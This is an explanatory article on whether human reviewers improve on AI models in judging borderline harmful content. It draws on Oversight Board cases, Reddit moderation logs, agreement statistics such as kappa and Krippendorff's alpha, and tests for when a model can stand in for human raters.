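# Do human reviewers add value over AI models in judging borderline harmful content?

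## What borderline harmful content is and who decides about it

Content moderation means deciding what users may publish on an online service. Companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, write rules against hate speech, threats and other harms. They apply those rules to more material than any workforce could read, so software makes most of the decisions. Companies that run chatbots have a similar job, because a user's message may be fiction, an expression of distress or planning for real harm. Most content is easy to judge under almost any rule. The debate over human reviewers is about borderline content, where it is unclear whether a rule has been broken and companies have traditionally relied on people to decide.

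In 2025 an Instagram user in Greece shared a podcast clip in which a drag queen described their own walk and clothes with a Greek slur for gay men. Meta took it down. Meta forbids slurs but lets people use them about themselves or in an empowering way, provided the intent is clear. A reviewer therefore can't judge by the word alone and has to work out from a short video who is speaking and about whom. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against its moderation, considered this removal and four others in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). One of the others was a video from India about a nineteenth-century revolutionary, Udaiya Chamar, whose name includes the word at issue. Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised them.

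Threats are hard to judge in a different way, because their meaning can depend on facts outside the post. In February 2025 a user complained that Senegal's debt under its former president, Macky Sall, had nearly equalled the country's economic output, and added that Sall deserved "the public guillotine". Meta removed the post as a threat of violence and later restored it. According to the Oversight Board's *Statement Against the Former President of Senegal*, Meta reasoned that the post condemned the misreporting of economic data, that Sall lived abroad, and that the guillotine is not a modern method of execution. A reader would have to know most of this already. Sometimes the moderation process also gets the words wrong. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) includes an Urdu post asking God to "damn" corrupt officials, which Meta had first translated as a wish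 that God "drown those bastards".

A chatbot company may be the only party that sees what a user writes to the chatbot. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Management decided that the activity was not a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" and blocked the account. Eight months later the user, according to the authorities, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators had recommended alerting the police and that the public relations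 side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". Even a reviewer who understood the conversation perfectly would have had to weigh the user's privacy against other people's safety. The killings make the decision look terrible, but they do not by themselves establish what a careful reviewer should have concluded in June.

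### What makes a case borderline

A borderline case is an item on which competent reviewers applying the same rule reach different decisions. The slur and guillotine removals probably don't qualify, because Meta conceded them without dispute, which suggests that informed readers with time to look would mostly have agreed about them. They were still hard to judge at first, but the Board does not specify whether a person or an automated system made the initial decisions, so these cases are not evidence for or against human review. The OpenAI case does look borderline, since people with access to the same conversations seem to have disagreed.

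Both sorts appear in the records of Reddit, where volunteers moderate topic communities called subreddits. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits over five years. It counted a case as disputed when at least two moderators took contrasting actions on the same item. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case. In nearly half of those cases, at least one "moderator" was a bot, and usually the bot had removed something that a person then restored. For example, one word filter removed a comment about body fat because it contained "europoor". Such reversals count as disputes but don't show that two people disagreed. Trolling and brigading (users of one community descending on another to disrupt it) made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while formatting rules caused little disagreement.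 The one-in-seven figure shouldn't be generalized to other platforms, because the communities had opted into public logging and were mostly political or controversial.

Content can be rare or severe without being borderline. A slur coined last week may be missing from every training set, yet all reviewers may still recognize it as a slur. A plain, detailed death threat is severe, but it is clear which rule it breaks.

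The comments a model is unsure about are not always the ones that divide human raters. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared a cheap commercial decision model's confidence with rater disagreement on 142,658 comments, each labelled with the share of raters who had called it toxic. The sample deliberately overrepresented contested comments. The model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.04. For example, the model gave a 0.96 probability of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters had called toxic. The size of the gap depends on the model, as specialist toxicity models tended to be less confident where raters disagreed. But a platform that sends people only the cases where its model has low confidence cannot assume that people find the same cases hard.

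### From detection to appeal

The process typically starts when a user reports a post or software scans it. A model then scores how likely the post is to break a rule. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a near-certain violation and sends less certain cases to a queue for human review. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that software routes queued posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Users can appeal the outcome.

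According to a description Meta last updated in November 2024, three main factors determine the order of its human review queue: severity, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to violate a rule. None of these measures whether reviewers would disagree, so a mild borderline post that few people have seen may wait a long time for human review, or never get it. Meta also wrote that people tend to make better decisions than technology about nuanced and novel content. That claim needs testing, and Meta gave no figures to support it.

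One Japanese reply on Threads went through nearly the whole review sequence. In January 2024 a user answered a post about a fundraising scandal by calling Prime Minister Fumio Kishida a tax evader and adding hashtags with a phrase that translates as "drop dead". The reply got no likes and one report, for bullying. Three weeks later a human reviewer found that it broke a different rule, on violence and incitement. The user appealed, and a second human reviewer upheld the removal. Meta decided that both reviewers had been wrong only when the Oversight Board took the case. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Protects Political Speech Critical of Outgoing Japanese Prime Minister* records that both reviewers spoke Japanese and understood the local politics.

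The trouble was that Meta does not let its frontline reviewers assess whether a threat is sincere, rather than any ignorance on their part. They remove any post that contains a threatening statement and a target. The Board also criticised the rule because Meta gave extra protection to "high-risk persons" without telling users clearly who they were. Two people made the same decision and, in the Board's view, both were wrong. A model with the same instructions would quite possibly have done the same, since human reviewers can add judgement only where they are allowed to use it.

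The Kishida reply was a wrongful removal, meaning action against content that the rules allow. The opposite error is a missed violation, which leaves up content that the rules forbid, and it can go uncorrected through just as many checks. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes an Instagram meme whose historical claims the Board found to be false or distorted. Users reported it six times. Automated systems closed four of the reports, human reviewers cleared the post on the other two, and software closed a later appeal without human review.

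### Who decides

Several kinds of people take part in this process. Professional moderators are paid to apply a platform's written rules, usually quickly. Volunteer moderators look after a community they belong to and often write its rules as well. The Reddit logs include 783 volunteer moderators and 67 automated accounts that took 44% of the actions. Crowd reviewers are non-specialists, such as ordinary users or paid online raters, whose separate judgements a platform or researcher combines. Policy experts write the rules or handle cases that others escalate to them, and the Oversight Board's members do similar work from outside the company.

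The simplest automated tool is the word filter. A classifier is a model trained to score or label content for a fixed category of harm. Google's Perspective, for example, scores comments for toxicity. A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can take a written policy as input and apply it. Dave Willner, who was OpenAI's first head of trust and safety and now sells such systems, argues that this lets a company test a change to the policy's wording at once, while retraining classifiers or human teams takes months. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports his talk and a finding by Kristina Gligoric and collaborators. In at least 15–20% of cases, leading commercial LLMs of 2025 failed to distinguish a prohibited statement from a post quoting it to argue against it. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the problem substantially.

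Running an LLM on every post is often too slow and expensive for a large platform. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes LLMs as specialists for the sarcastic or culturally awkward cases that smaller models fail on. Meta's 2024 description gave people roughly the same role. The paper also describes LLMs that summarise evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations of their decisions, so a model may already have contributed to a "human" decision.

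Platforms automated moderation in stages, beginning with spam filters, keyword lists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Machine-learning classifiers arrived around 2016. According to a short history by the digital-rights group EFF, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that AI flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed, and did so before any person saw it. When the pandemic sent many moderators home in 2020, companies adopted automation that they later kept. Meta said in January 2025 that it would use LLMs for second opinions on some content, and TikTok announced that August that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. In 2026 Meta replaced many human reviewers with more advanced models. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes this change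 through staff complaints.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose a model checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules.

| | Rules forbid it | Rules allow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes it | 80 | 40 (wrongful removals) | 120 |
| Model leaves it up | 20 (missed violations) | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 940 posts correctly, an accuracy of 94%, but a program that never removed anything would score 90%. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the model caught, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. A model can easily raise either one by letting the other fall, so researchers often combine them in the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Here the F1 score is 0.73.

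F1 for violations doesn't count the 860 posts that the model correctly left alone. Macro-F1 includes them by taking the plain average of F1 for violations and F1 for allowed posts (0.97 in the table), which is about 0.85. On a balanced test, where half the items are violations, deciding by coin flip removes half of each group. Precision and recall are then 0.5 for both categories, and so is macro-F1. This baseline changes with the share of violations, and on the 1,000 posts above it would be about 0.40.

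Alipour and colleagues tested six LLMs on equal numbers of approved and removed Reddit comments, giving them each subreddit's description and rules. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases that humans had handled and about 0.51 on cases where human moderators had contradicted each other, which is no better than chance. But it also scored only about 0.51 on *undisputed* cases involving bots, so disagreement cannot be the whole explanation. Moderators and bots sometimes act on an account's age or a whole thread, which the models weren't given. The six models, which include GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, are also well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

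Yadav's treatment accounts for the cost of each mistake, which F1 and macro-F1 do not. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *M* the cost of a missed violation, *W* the cost of a wrongful removal and *H* the cost of asking a person. Leaving the post up has an average cost of *M* × *p*, and removing it has an average cost of *W* × (1 − *p*). Without a reviewer, removal has the lower average cost once *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a missed violation costs four times as much as a wrongful removal, this threshold is 0.2. If a human review also costs half as much as a wrongful removal, asking a person has the lowest average cost when *p* is between 0.125 and 0.5, so the posts worth sending to a reviewer are more likely to be allowed than to break the rule.

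The scheme charges a flat fee for the reviewer and treats the reviewer's answer as final. Yadav acknowledges this, calling escalation a shift of authority that need not recover any objective truth. That may be good enough for a company's accounts, but it leaves out the question of whether the reviewer's answer is any better than the model's.

### What a reviewer adds

Added value is how much a reviewer improves the final decisions, compared with the same process without one. It doesn't depend only on whether people or models are more accurate on their own. For example, the model in the table makes 60 mistakes. If it passed its 100 most doubtful posts to a person, it might have got 30 of them wrong itself. If the person gets 25 wrong, total mistakes fall to 55, even though the person is right on only 75% of those posts and the model is right on 94% of all posts. If the person gets 35 wrong,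 total mistakes rise to 65.

A human reviewer's value alongside an AI model depends as much on whether their errors overlap with the model's as on their skill. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a source of information on its own from its value to someone who already has another source. In its medical example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive verdict then means about a 7% chance of disease. A second positive verdict raises the chance to about 83% if the two make their errors independently, but adds nothing if they always err on the same patients. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned the same rules as the model and misreads the same jokes adds nothing to its verdict, however high their accuracy score.

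A reviewer adds value if the process makes fewer errors with them than without them, even if the person would have done better still unaided. Researchers on human-AI teams often set a stricter standard called complementarity, discussed in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which requires the team to make fewer errors than either the person or the AI alone. Even the weaker standard is far from guaranteed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and moderation is a decision task. The combination usually beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.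 The experiments covered many fields and older systems, and the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23, but they are still a reason to measure what a reviewer adds rather than assume it is positive.

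## Disagreement between reviewers and what counts as a correct decision

To measure what a human reviewer adds, researchers score people and models against a reference label, the decision they treat as correct. For a plain death threat, almost any way of choosing the label gives the same result. For borderline content, the label depends on whom the researchers ask, and that choice can change whether a model scores better or worse than a human reviewer.

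### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers make the same decision. This flatters them, because two people deciding at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 posts.

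| | Ben removes | Ben leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana removes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana leaves up | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each removes 30% of posts. If they chose those posts at random, they would both remove 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and both leave up 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

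Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high, if one label is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben had both removed the same 2 posts and each had removed 10 others that the other left up. They would still agree on 80 posts out of 100, but chance agreement would be 0.79 and kappa only about 0.05. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists this among the known paradoxes of agreement statistics. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark, agreement between GPT-4o's labels and human majority votes on whether a response was relevant was high, yet kappa was only 0.63 because nearly all the responses were relevant. A low kappa is still informative. Ana and Ben would agree on only 2 of the 22 posts that either of them wanted to remove, and those 22 are the posts a platform cares about.

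Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works for any number of reviewers and allows for items that some of them skipped. It can also handle ordered scales, counting "safe" against "definitely unsafe" as a larger disagreement than "safe" against "probably safe". For the table above, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. There is no natural threshold for good agreement, and a value is hard to interpret without comparing it to values from similar tasks.

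### How much reviewers disagree

Ross and colleagues (2016) found that showing raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews this and other early results. In one study, crowd workers labelled 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement score of 92%. But a majority of raters called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and only 1.3% got that label unanimously. So roughly three-quarters of the tweets that most raters considered hateful had at least one rater who disagreed. Even expert moderators of a popular subreddit disagreed about 29% of removed posts, with a kappa of 0.46.

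Raters disagree about most comments when asked broader questions. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), there was some disagreement on 85% of comments. Raters were judging how toxic each comment was and whether they were comfortable seeing it online, so reviewers would not necessarily dispute 85% of removals.

Much of the research on chatbot safety uses DICES, a dataset released in 2023. Its smaller part, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which crowd workers steered Google's LaMDA chatbot towards sensitive topics. Another 112 crowd workers then each rated all 350 conversations on five criteria, including harm, unfair bias and misinformation (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024, *Annotation alignment*). If a rater ticks any of the five, that counts as an unsafe rating. Few datasets have so many ratings of each conversation, so researchers can tell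 one that 90% of raters consider unsafe from one that 55% do.

Agreement on DICES-350 is low. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, calculated an alpha of 0.20. They found 0.38 on a dataset of moral judgements about real-life anecdotes and 0.72 on ConvAbuse, a dataset about abuse in conversations with AI systems. People naming the object in a small photograph reached 0.88. People can therefore agree quite well about some harmful content, such as abuse. The DICES raters had a vaguer question to answer, about conversations picked for their sensitive topics.

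Many studies from 2025 and 2026 report agreement between a model and people. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), LLMs judging safety agreed with human raters 62–71% of the time overall and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot responses in South Asian languages, reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators. It rises to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", count as smaller disagreements. The benchmark's developers take this as a sign that many of the differences come from borderline cases, but the rise is small and leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Whether 0.64 is a good result also depends on how well human annotators would agree with each other. GPT-4o did about as well as possible if two of them would have reached 0.65, but badly if they would have reached 0.90.

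### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreement comes from slips. A tired reviewer overlooks the word "not" or clicks the wrong button, and would answer differently if asked again.

Even careful reviewers can disagree when the rules are unclear. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separate three criteria that moderation benchmarks usually merge into one label: whether harmful language dominates the text, whether the author has a harmful intention, and whether the text contains detail that someone could use to do harm. A news report that quotes a racist chant at length might meet the first criterion but not the second. If raters are told only to decide whether a post is "harmful", two of them can reach different decisions because they apply different criteria, and each can be correct by the criterion they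 used.

Merged labels also hide mistakes by models. On a set of news-site comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of the violations under the merged label but only 25% of the comments that broke the intention criterion. The 25% is approximate because Zhang and colleagues derived the labels for the separate criteria by applying a formula to GPT-4.1's ratings, but the labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

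Sometimes one reviewer knows something that the other doesn't. Almost 40% of the comments in the Reddit logs were there because moderators had put the whole discussion thread under review, so a rater shown only the comment would not see the reason for the decision. Alipour and colleagues also examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by two human moderators. On average, the moderator who reversed a decision had been in the role 51 days longer than the moderator who made it. The longer-serving moderators may have known more about the community and its regular troublemakers. But 51 days is not much extra experience, and junior moderators could also have been reluctant to overrule senior ones.

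Finally, people who have the same facts and understand the rule the same way may still want different things from it. Gordon and colleagues mention interviews in which video creators, journalists, politicians and activists had very different ideas of what harassment is. People's identity and experience affect such judgements too.

These causes call for different responses, but they are hard to tell apart in a spreadsheet of labels, where each shows up as a 3–2 vote. A second look catches many slips. Better instructions and more context help both people and models with the next two causes. Where values differ, a more accurate reviewer, human or AI, can't settle the disagreement, because the platform hasn't yet decided what counts as a correct decision.

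### Removing the noise

Gordon and colleagues devised the disagreement deconvolution, a method for estimating how much disagreement would remain without slips and passing changes of mind. It starts from each rater's primary label, the answer they would give most often if they could judge the same item many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers.

Nobody can observe a primary label directly, but some datasets contain repeat judgements, where a rater unknowingly judged the same item twice. Let *f* be the probability that a rater departs from their primary label in any one judgement. In a yes-or-no task, the two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the primary label, so the rate of self-contradiction is *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

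The researchers applied this to the Jigsaw dataset, which contains 1.8 million online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least four people, and includes about 100,000 repeat judgements. They grouped comments by how the vote had split, assuming that people are less consistent when the vote is close. For comments that 55–60% of raters had called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives an *f* of about 0.18.

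For a comment that six raters called toxic and four did not, the method estimates that 54% of the labels are stable judgements of "toxic" and 28% are stable judgements of "not toxic", and it discards the other 18% as noise. The stable judgements split about 66 to 34, so most of the disagreement remains. For each comment, the researchers then draw ten labels from this cleaned distribution and score a model against all of them, so that the model gets credit in proportion to how many people would agree with it.

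Models score much lower after the correction. Scores are given as ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model built on a popular design from a public competition scored 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 after the correction. Its precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

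The researchers also scored an imaginary oracle that always gives the majority's answer and so scores a perfect 1 on the ordinary test. After the correction, its ROC AUC was also 0.73 and its recall was 0.49, so a weak model does not explain the low scores. The oracle did much better on tasks with clearer answers, with a corrected accuracy of 91% on identifying objects in photographs and 99.7% on choosing the intended meaning of a word.

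The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. A second way of estimating the noise, which needs no repeat judgements, put the oracle's corrected ROC AUC at 0.81. When the researchers checked the method on comments that some people had rated at least three times, it moved measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the target value. The method also treats any stable answer as an opinion, so it can count raters as holding a minority view when they misread the same irony every time or would have accepted either decision.

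Still, the ceiling would apply to the models of 2026 as much as to those of 2021, since no yes-or-no decision can satisfy people who want opposite things. It also applies to human reviewers. If people split 66–34 over a comment, a moderator's single decision will go against at least 34% of them, so a model's low corrected score is not evidence that a person would do better.

### Choosing a reference label

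Researchers and platforms still have to score decisions against something. An expert ruling is the natural choice when the aim is to apply a written policy, since experts know the policy and can take their time. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared labels from trust-and-safety experts with those of more than 100 crowd raters on 350 chatbot conversations. Their disagreements were related to the conversation's structure, its content and the reasons for the ratings, which suggests that careless rating by the crowd doesn't fully explain them. The researchers therefore object to treating the expert label as the truth and any different label as an error.

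"Expert" or "human" labels can also be less independent than they sound. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with AI companions, one trained annotator labelled each conversation. These labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the combined verdict of six open models. The annotator then reviewed the labels with the models' predictions in view and finalized them. This may have corrected some mistakes, but it probably also pulled the labels towards the models' predictions, which would inflate the scores of similar models tested on the benchmark later.

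Majority vote is easy to apply and cancels out many individual mistakes, but it records a 3–2 decision and a 5–0 decision identically. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant study how such aggregation affects safety data, which they think often has no clear ground truth to recover.

Treating the outcome of an appeal or internal review as correct has the advantage that somebody looked at the case again. Alipour and colleagues took a similar approach, treating the last action on a Reddit comment as correct because it was the decision that stood. By that standard, a moderator overruled by a colleague is always wrong. Appeal outcomes also exist only for decisions that somebody challenged, so a platform that scored its reviewers on these alone would learn little about their other decisions.

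There is a case for asking the people targeted by hate speech to judge it. A majority that has never heard a coded insult will vote that it is harmless. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that often only one rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, spots the offence. A majority vote would mark that rater as mistaken. But the members of a group rarely all agree, so a platform that adopts this standard has to decide which of them to ask.

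*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes the choice of judges explicit. Whoever runs it allocates jury seats to people with particular characteristics, for example half the seats to women. A model trained on a large set of individual ratings predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their votes and combines the results into a verdict. According to Stanford's HAI institute, content moderators who tried the system chose juries more diverse than the dataset's pool of raters, which changed 14% of the toxicity decisions. None of the jurors reads the comment, so the human contribution is choosing whose views count, and the verdict depends on how well the model has learned those views.

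### How the choice can decide who wins

If five reviewers split 3–2 on every post, with different people in the minority each time, a model that always predicts the majority scores 100% against the majority label. The average reviewer scores 60%, because only three of the five agree with that label on any post. If the company's policy team then reviews the posts and sides with the minority every time, the model scores 0% and the average reviewer 40%, even though none of their answers have changed.

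The model's perfect score in the first case makes it a better choice than a reviewer picked at random if a platform wants the majority view and can get only one opinion per post. But the model adds nothing to the combined vote of the five people, which also scores 100%. A fair test of whether models beat people would have to specify how many people judge each post.

Movva and colleagues asked five LLMs to rate the DICES-350 conversations and correlated the ratings with the share of the 112 human raters who had called each conversation unsafe. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. GPT-4 was asked to analyse each conversation before giving a verdict, and its ratings, reduced to safe or unsafe, had a correlation of 0.59. The median human rater reached 0.51, and GPT-4 did better than about four raters in five. But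 averaging the ratings of three randomly chosen raters gave a correlation of 0.72.

In the same data, GPT-4 did better than one typical person but worse than three typical people together, and a company could cite either result to defend its staffing plans. The human average was very stable, with a correlation of 0.95 between the averages of two randomly split halves of the raters. Random noise among the raters therefore can't be the main reason GPT-4's ratings differed from the human average.

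GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters had called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for advice on a topic such as relationships or money, and the chatbot had given a bland answer. The raters seem to have disliked a chatbot advising on such matters at all. GPT-4 also flagged 21 conversations that most raters had accepted. Fifteen of these involved either biased statements that raters did not find harmful, such as positive stereotypes, or neutral replies to hateful remarks, which GPT-4 apparently flagged because the chatbot did not object. All 48 disagreements count as GPT-4's mistakes if the majority rating is treated as correct, but many would count as the raters' mistakes under a policy that permits harmless advice and forbids stereotyping.

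GPT-4 is long out of date, but a stronger model would not necessarily match the crowd's judgments of these conversations more closely, because its developers may have trained it to judge them differently.

### When a model may stand in for a rater

Researchers used to justify replacing human raters with a model by reporting its accuracy or kappa, with no agreed level at which it became good enough. Calderon and colleagues proposed a formal procedure, the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and it compares the model with each rater in turn:

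1. Set one rater aside, say Ana.
2. For each item, compare how many of the remaining raters agree with the model and how many agree with Ana.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's share, because human work costs more, and test whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
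5. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test avoids one unfairness in ordinary scoring, where a rater's own vote helps to determine the majority label. But it still favours a model that follows the majority. In the 3–2 example, setting aside a reviewer from the majority leaves the others split 2–2, so the model and that reviewer tie. Setting aside a reviewer from the minority leaves a 3–1 split, so the model wins. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, no model can do better on this test than one that always predicts the majority vote. They recognise that this is a poor ideal for hate speech and suggest a variant that gives minority votes more weight.

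The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. A model can therefore fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker and still pass. This may suit a researcher on a tight budget, but for a platform, a pass means only that the model is good value, not that it judges as well as the expert.

In their 2025 experiments, at least one of six LLMs passed on nine of ten datasets. None of the datasets was about moderating harmful content. The closest was a set of chatbot replies to queer teenagers seeking emotional support, in which raters assessed ten aspects of each reply. All the models passed on sensitivity and failed on four other aspects. The harder aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

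The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with large crowds. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement in November 2026. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and compares alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if agreement after the swap is reliably no more than a set margin below agreement among the humans alone. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement.

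They ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt that made them reason step by step, and in 47% with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset with any prompt. The result depended more on the dataset than on the model, so passing on restaurant reviews is weak evidence that a model would pass on threats or slurs.

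On DICES-350, four models passed with their best prompts: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, which the pooled result had hidden. These results are weak evidence that Gemma is the best judge of safety. Human alpha on this dataset is 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend using the test. The allowance at that level is 0.08, so a model could in principle pass while lowering the panel's alpha from 0.20 to just above 0.12. Choosing the best of several prompts also gives each model more than one chance to pass.

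The test seems to work where right answers exist. On a set of photographs with known contents, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human rater, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. No such check is available for contested content, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human raters. If the model and the whole panel miss the same coded slur, the test counts this as agreement.

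Both tests can show whether a platform could replace one of its raters with a model, but not whether adding a person would correct the model's mistakes.

### Whether policy enforcement has right answers

Someone who runs a moderation team might object that most of this evidence is irrelevant, because the people who rated DICES and the Jigsaw comments were giving their impressions of safety and toxicity. A professional moderator has the narrower job of applying rules the platform has already set. The moderator's personal idea of harassment should not matter, and a decision either follows from the rule or doesn't. On this view, disagreement among trained reviewers is error, and a company can score both people and models against a careful reading of its policy.

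Much of this is right. Crowd data probably overstate how often trained reviewers would disagree, and many decisions are plainly wrong under any reading of the rule, such as the word filter's removal of the comment about body fat. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a study that used Reddit's own moderation system, accepts the premise and argues that evaluators should check whether a model's decisions can be justified under the written rules, instead of scoring the model by its agreement with past human decisions. A model trained and scored on those past decisions learns the habits of earlier moderators, including some that the rules don't support.

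But the same study borrows from legal theory the idea that every rule has a *penumbra*, an area where more than one outcome is defensible. A ban on "vehicles in the park" clearly covers a lorry, but whether it covers a child's electric scooter is open to argument. Expert moderators with shared rules and long practice do disagree (the subreddit kappa was 0.46), and so do the volunteers in the Reddit logs, where about one action in seven belonged to a disputed case. Some of those disputes come from slips or missing context, but probably not all, since many concern a user's intent.

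Following a rule correctly also doesn't guarantee the right decision. The two reviewers who removed the "drop dead" reply to Japan's prime minister arguably followed Meta's instructions, but the Oversight Board considered both decisions wrong. A company that scored reviewers only on compliance would have recorded two correct decisions and seen no need to change the rule.

For borderline content, it therefore makes sense to count errors separately from cases where the rule supports either outcome. A decision is an error if no reasonable reading of the rule supports it, and a person or model that makes fewer errors is better at the job. In cases where the rule supports either outcome, scoring against a single reference label favors reviewers who share the preferences of whoever chose the label. Someone still has to judge which readings are reasonable, and people will disagree about that too,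 though probably less often than about the posts.

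## Accuracy of human reviewers and models on the same content

The case for replacing human reviewers with models has four steps:

1. Models make fewer mistakes than reviewers on average.
2. Models also make fewer mistakes than reviewers on borderline content.
3. The mistakes that the tests count are the mistakes that matter.
4. Platforms can therefore do without reviewers.

The figures Meta has published to support replacing reviewers with models mostly measure average performance. Even if they are correct, the company might still need its reviewers. For example, its models might outperform reviewers only on easy posts, or avoid many trivial mistakes but make a few terrible ones.

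### Meta's figures for its own models

In May 2025, Meta wrote that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), a US public radio station. In March 2026, it reported in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) that in early tests, newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. The systems also found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no review team had caught.

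In Meta's internal tests, LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a June 2026 Financial Times story. LLMs had already taken over about half of the review requests that would have gone to people. Meta wanted to raise that share above 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also reported. The Financial Times's sources thought the main purpose of the change was to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the reason is quality.

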